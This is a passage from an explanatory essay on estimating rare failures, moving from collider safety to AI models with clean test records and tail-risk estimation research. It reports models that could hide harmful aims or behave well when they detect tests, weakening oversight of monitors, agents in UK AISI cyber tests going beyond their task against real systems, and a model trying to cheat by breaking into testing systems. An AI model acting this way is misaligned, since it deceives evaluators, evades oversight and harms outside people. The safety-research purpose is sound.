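Thomas's argument is stronger. Defenders of the anthropic shadow have to explain why Jill may learn from the Earth's history while the people who live there may not, and using the narrow comparison group seems to throw away evidence. Thomas's argument also changes one of Ord and colleagues' examples. They cited Tegmark and Bostrom's correction as proof that RHIC had run for five years on a flawed safety report. If Thomas is right, the report was sound on that point and the correction was mistaken, so the example still shows experts getting a safety argument wrong.

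For colliders, the dispute over using the Earth's survival as evidence matters mainly for vacuum decay, since other planets and dense stars provide evidence about the other dangers that does not depend on our survival. Even for vacuum decay, the dispute changes the 95% bound on the natural rate by less than a factor of two, while Kent's objection to comparing natural and artificial collisions changes the bound for colliders by a factor of 100.

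## AI models whose tests found no harmful act

Developers can run an AI model thousands of times before release, and they normally survive any failures they find. But they can't run it nearly as often as the public will. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day.

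Suppose a model completes 10,000 test runs without a harmful act. By the rule of three, its failure probability could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 harmful acts in a billion uses. A much safer model, with a failure probability of one in a million, would have the same clean record 99% of the time and would still commit about 1,000 harmful acts in a billion uses. To lower the upper bound to one harmful act in a billion uses, a developer would need three billion clean runs. Those runs would also have to be independent, which they seldom are when one team or one program writes the test prompts.

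### Estimating a probability without an example

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a research programme on failures too rare to find by testing. In its example, an AI engineering assistant must never propose anything that would cause large-scale harm, and a second program, the detector, recognises such proposals. The aim is to estimate the probability that a randomly drawn request leads to a proposal that sets off the detector.

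Developers usually red-team a model, which means that people or programs search for requests that bring out harmful behaviour. The developer then trains the model to handle those requests safely. If the search finds nothing, there may still be harmful requests that were too rare or too strange for it to find. Users may try things the red team didn't think of, and some will search harder than it did. A model with harmful aims might also behave well whenever it detected that it was in training.

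The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of a harmful act without finding a request that causes one. A model that hid harmful aims would occasionally mistake a test for real use and act on them. Even if this happened very rarely, it would be more likely than a harmless model producing an elaborate catastrophe by accident, which has almost no chance of happening. A rough estimate could therefore be enough to tell the two models apart.

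One way to estimate the probability of a harmful act is to identify the model's internal features that are involved and multiply their probabilities. If the detector goes off only when 20 features are strongly active at once, and each is strongly active for 1 input in 100, multiplying gives (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. This assumes the features are independent, which may be false, as it was for mortgage defaults. If one request in a million is of an unusual kind that strongly activates all 20, the true probability is at least 10^−6, which is 10^34 times higher.

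A more systematic method works through the whole neural network, the kind of program on which these models are built. A network processes its input in layers, and the numbers it computes at each layer are called activations. The researchers start with a bell curve in many dimensions that describes the inputs. They find the bell curve that best fits the activations after the first layer, then repeat this layer by layer until they reach the detector's output. But the best fit depends mostly on typical activations. A feature that matters only in catastrophes barely affects it, so the method may miss the feature most important to the estimate. The Center had not yet found a measure of fit that avoids this problem, and in its experiments the new methods had not outperformed ones that search for harmful inputs.

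### Small models with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on models small enough to find the true probabilities by brute force. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. These models had one, two or four layers and always chose the token with the highest score. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token.

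Wu and Hilton drew random inputs from eight sources, such as English words, Spanish text and strings of hexadecimal digits. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each source and chose as many as 256 tokens that were the model's top prediction for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each estimation method could then use only about 65,000 runs. In that many runs, simple counting would miss a one-in-a-million event 94% of the time.

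The searching methods use importance sampling. The program draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare event more common than it is under the real distribution p. To correct for this, it counts each input x that triggers the event as p(x)/q(x) and every other input as zero, then averages these values to get the estimate. Suppose only one input triggers the event, with a probability of one in a million under p and 1 in 100 under q. In 1,000 draws from q, it turns up about ten times and counts as 1/10,000 each time, so the average is about one in a million, matching its probability under p.

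The hard part is choosing q. One of Wu and Hilton's methods measures how much each input token tends to raise the target's score, and gives higher probability to the tokens that raise it, treating each position separately. The other uses MCMC to move between whole inputs, favouring those that give the target a high score, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together. Like any MCMC simulation, it may never reach some regions of the input space. If neither method finds a triggering input, the estimate is zero.

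Wu and Hilton's main method of extrapolation does not need a triggering input. It records the activations just before the model's final step for about 65,000 random inputs and splits each into two parts. One part lies along a direction that pushes strongly towards the target token, and the other contains everything else. The method then combines every first part with every second part, giving about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counts how many would give the target token the highest score. If the two parts contribute equally to the event, the method needs only about 32,000 real runs to detect a one-in-a-billion event. This works if the two parts are independent, but the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

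The table converts Wu and Hilton's results into typical error factors, using the average squared error of the logarithm of each estimate. A factor of 5 means a typical estimate was about five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Search, one position at a time | 4 | 6 | 7 |
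| Search with MCMC | 6 | 6 | 5 |

An error factor of 5 is good for events this rare, but the figures overstate the methods' accuracy. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer estimating the risk of a real harmful act would have no true probabilities to fit such a formula to. The task was also much easier than the real one because it involved only single tokens. A developer could block a dangerous token, but serious harm would probably involve long plans and many actions.

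More runs improved the recombination method only up to a point, and it never matched the searches. Its remaining error came from the false assumption of independence, which more data cannot correct. Wu and Hilton still want better methods of this kind, because sometimes a search is hopeless. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns each input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but estimating that code's probability is easy if one treats the codes as random.

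### What the 2026 follow-ups added

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment. The searching methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through nine thresholds, the event's probability is one in a billion, but each stage needs only a modest sample. After each threshold, the program discards the activations that fell short, copies the survivors and uses MCMC to spread the copies out. The result depends heavily on how the program models ordinary activations. In tuning runs, a bell curve typically gave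 a loss about five times that of a curve with heavier tails. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails, which longer runs would not have fixed.

The best method depended on how errors were scored. The new method had a lower squared error of the logarithm than recombination on all three models. Recombination did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates. The second way of scoring is usually more sensible for a developer deciding whether to release a model, since a false alarm creates some extra work but a missed danger may have much worse consequences.

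Angell and colleagues (2026) go beyond single tokens and estimate how often a model will give a harmful answer to one fixed question. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then use importance sampling to correct for the alteration. This needs far fewer samples than simple counting, but someone still has to choose the question.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, the fixed numbers that determine its behaviour, without running it on examples. They describe the activations at each layer by their averages, correlations and higher-order terms called cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, and calculate how these quantities change from layer to layer. For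 networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as events became rarer.

This is progress, because it shows that a calculation can beat sampling without finding any example of the event. But the networks had random weights and simple random inputs. Training creates structure that random weights lack, and a trained model's harmful behaviour would be part of that structure. Wu and colleagues hope that methods like theirs could eventually help developers train models with much lower risks of catastrophe.

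### From the worst prompts to a billion uses

Jones and colleagues study full-sized models and keep the test prompts, but they learn more from each one. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. A single harmless answer doesn't reveal this probability. A prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer is a kind of precursor that can be detected before anything has gone wrong.

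They then look at how the worst prompts get worse as the number of prompts grows. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, they assume that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n once n is large, which the statistical theory of extreme values gives some reason to expect. They take the ten worst test prompts, transform each probability p to −log(−log p), fit a straight line to the results, and extend it.

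Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 1,000. The second probability is the square root of the first. If every tenfold increase in prompts has the same effect, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a probability of about 3%, and the worst in 100,000 about 18%. A developer who had seen nothing worse than one in 1,000 would therefore expect a harmful act soon after release.

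To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against much larger samples. Most of the tests measured the probability of a particular harmful answer or keyword, which is quick to calculate. For comparison, they also fitted a standard curve, the log-normal, to all the test prompts instead of just the worst ten. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into factors.

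| Forecast | Typical error, worst ten prompts | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 | 320 |

The log-normal curve fits the ordinary prompts but fails in the tail, much as the bell curve did for drivers on German motorways. It underestimated the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. The main method's forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but their average error was 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

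A smaller experiment used full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, though its answers may not match what it would do in a real situation.

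The largest forecasts extrapolated from about 100 prompts to a few hundred thousand. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of a million, which nobody has checked. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers will adapt and that people will find new uses for models. If a model behaves differently in a situation the tests leave out, the worst ten test prompts may not reveal it.

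### Trusting the most pessimistic theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action just before an AI system takes it. A Bayesian program, the "oracle", assigns probabilities to many theories of how the world works and updates those probabilities as data come in. It predicts harm using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, instead of averaging the theories' predictions.

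The program ranks theories by posterior probability to decide which are plausible. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the chance that an action causes harm is zero under the first, 0.1% under the second and 20% under the third. The weighted average is about 0.2%. If α is 0.5%, the program keeps all three theories and the bound is 20%. If α is 5%, it drops the third theory and the bound is 0.1%.

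If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the program never drops the true theory. This holds because, when the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's posterior probability does not rise on average, so there is at most a 5% chance that the posterior ever falls below a twentieth of the prior. As long as the program keeps the true theory, the bound is at least as high as the true risk. The data need not be independent, so the guarantee also covers a single trajectory. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound that holds after enough observations, but the theorem does not specify how many.

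This would have helped the observer of the two-regime system who gave the correct description a 1% prior and expected only about 34 failures after averaging. With α just below 0.05%, the program would have kept the correct description and used that description's figure of about 4,950 failures.

The main drawback is too much caution. A false theory that predicts disaster also stays in the set if it fits everything seen so far. The agent that never left its room would be stuck there even if it gave disaster a probability of only 1%.

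Bengio and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simple game. In each round, an agent chose one of ten options and received a reward that depended on which of 1,024 possible hidden patterns was in place. If the reward was too high, the game exploded and ended. A 95% guarantee would require α below about 1 in 20,000. With α close to zero, the program rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, the program rejected few actions and the agent often caused explosions. At values in between, the program did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes slightly better or worse.

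The game was small enough for the program to consider every theory. A real system would need another neural network to approximate the calculation, and an agent might learn to exploit that network's errors. The guarantee also fails if the true theory is missing from the list. These are serious obstacles, and the experiment gives little reason to think that a practical version would beat averaging. But the method directly addresses the problem of a clean record, because it continues to take a dangerous theory into account until there is evidence against it.

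### When a model suspects a test

All these methods are less reliable if the model behaves differently in tests than in use. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or inconsistent responses from the model's tools can reveal a test, and a model that detects one may give the answers its testers expect.

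A model can notice a test without behaving better because of it, and a model that suspected a test just as often in ordinary use would have the same reason to behave well there. But if suspicion does change a model's behaviour, far fewer of its clean runs may be evidence about ordinary use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of 10,000 clean runs, and only the other 1,000 resemble ordinary use. The upper bound on its failure probability then rises from 0.03% to 0.3%, which over a billion uses allows three million harmful acts instead of 300,000.

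According to AIAIAI.FYI, besides running fixed tests, OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and has automated agents look for misbehaviour.

Monitoring real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but it has become harder too. Developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before release, it checks how well such monitoring can work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from those tests that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

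A test can also miss harmful conduct because the test environment makes that conduct impossible. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tests that UK AISI ran in July 2026 to measure how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The institute gave the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and systems. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran, and it had resumed most of this work by October. The agents could not have acted against real people or systems from a sealed environment, so sealed tests would have produced a clean record however many were run.

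In another case, UK AISI set up a cyber test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model tried persistently to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. Tests that a model can pass honestly show little about what it will do when it can't, and nobody had planned to test that. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower limits because its automated monitor may miss some attempts.

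Neither case shows how often models would do such things in ordinary use, since the conditions were unusual. But people use AI agents in many different conditions, and some will give them open internet access or an impossible task.

### Whether an AI agent knows when it will fail

An AI agent that works for hours without supervision has to make its own judgments about risk, such as whether a change to a program is safe or whether a plan is likely to work. If it has never seen a certain kind of failure, it can underestimate the chance of it, as the managers who trusted the Space Shuttle's record did.

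AI models can be underconfident, despite their reputation for overconfidence. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. In October 2025, the agent had to estimate the chance that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. It noted that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that turnout in the general election had historically been 1.22 times as high, which gives 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and put the chance at 25%, but more than two million people voted.

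The example comes from 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, which human experts reviewed, so it can't show how well calibrated the agent was in general. The same review included an overconfident forecast, an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year. The peso lost about 5%. An agent that is too cautious in forecasting election turnout may also still overestimate the chance that its own code works. To measure how well agents predict their own success, testers would have to ask them for the chance of success before each task and compare the answers with the results, using tasks that someone else can mark.

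People on an online forum have argued about whether this kind of overconfidence could survive in a very capable agent. One side thinks it very unlikely, because an agent capable of causing a catastrophe must have learned from its mistakes in order to succeed at many difficult tasks. They argue that general overconfidence is one of the easiest mistakes to notice, since almost any kind of experiment reveals it, and that it is easy to correct, since the agent can lower all its stated probabilities of success.

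The other side replies that agents may learn from mistakes more slowly than people do, and that good calibration in one field may not carry over to another. An agent can calibrate itself by collecting past cases, testing its predictions on them and working out a correction. But in some fields the true answers are hard to obtain, and in others the agent may never have checked itself before a change in the world makes the field important. This side worries most about tasks like building a more capable successor or running a huge engineering project, where an agent might be sure that its plan was safe and get no second attempt.

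The sceptic disputed only that a capable agent would be overconfident about everything, and conceded that it might make poor predictions in fields with little data, which include the most dangerous cases. Suppose an agent finds that it fails at familiar tasks twice as often as it predicts, so it doubles all its estimates of failure. If it puts the risk of an unfamiliar task at 1 in 100,000 when the true risk is 1 in 100, the correction raises its estimate to 1 in 50,000, which is still 500 times too low.

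A capable agent could better estimate its chance of failure by looking at how often others had failed at similar tasks, as Feynman did with earlier rockets. But it would have to accept that record as evidence about itself, and it could find a reason its own case was different as easily as NASA's officials did.
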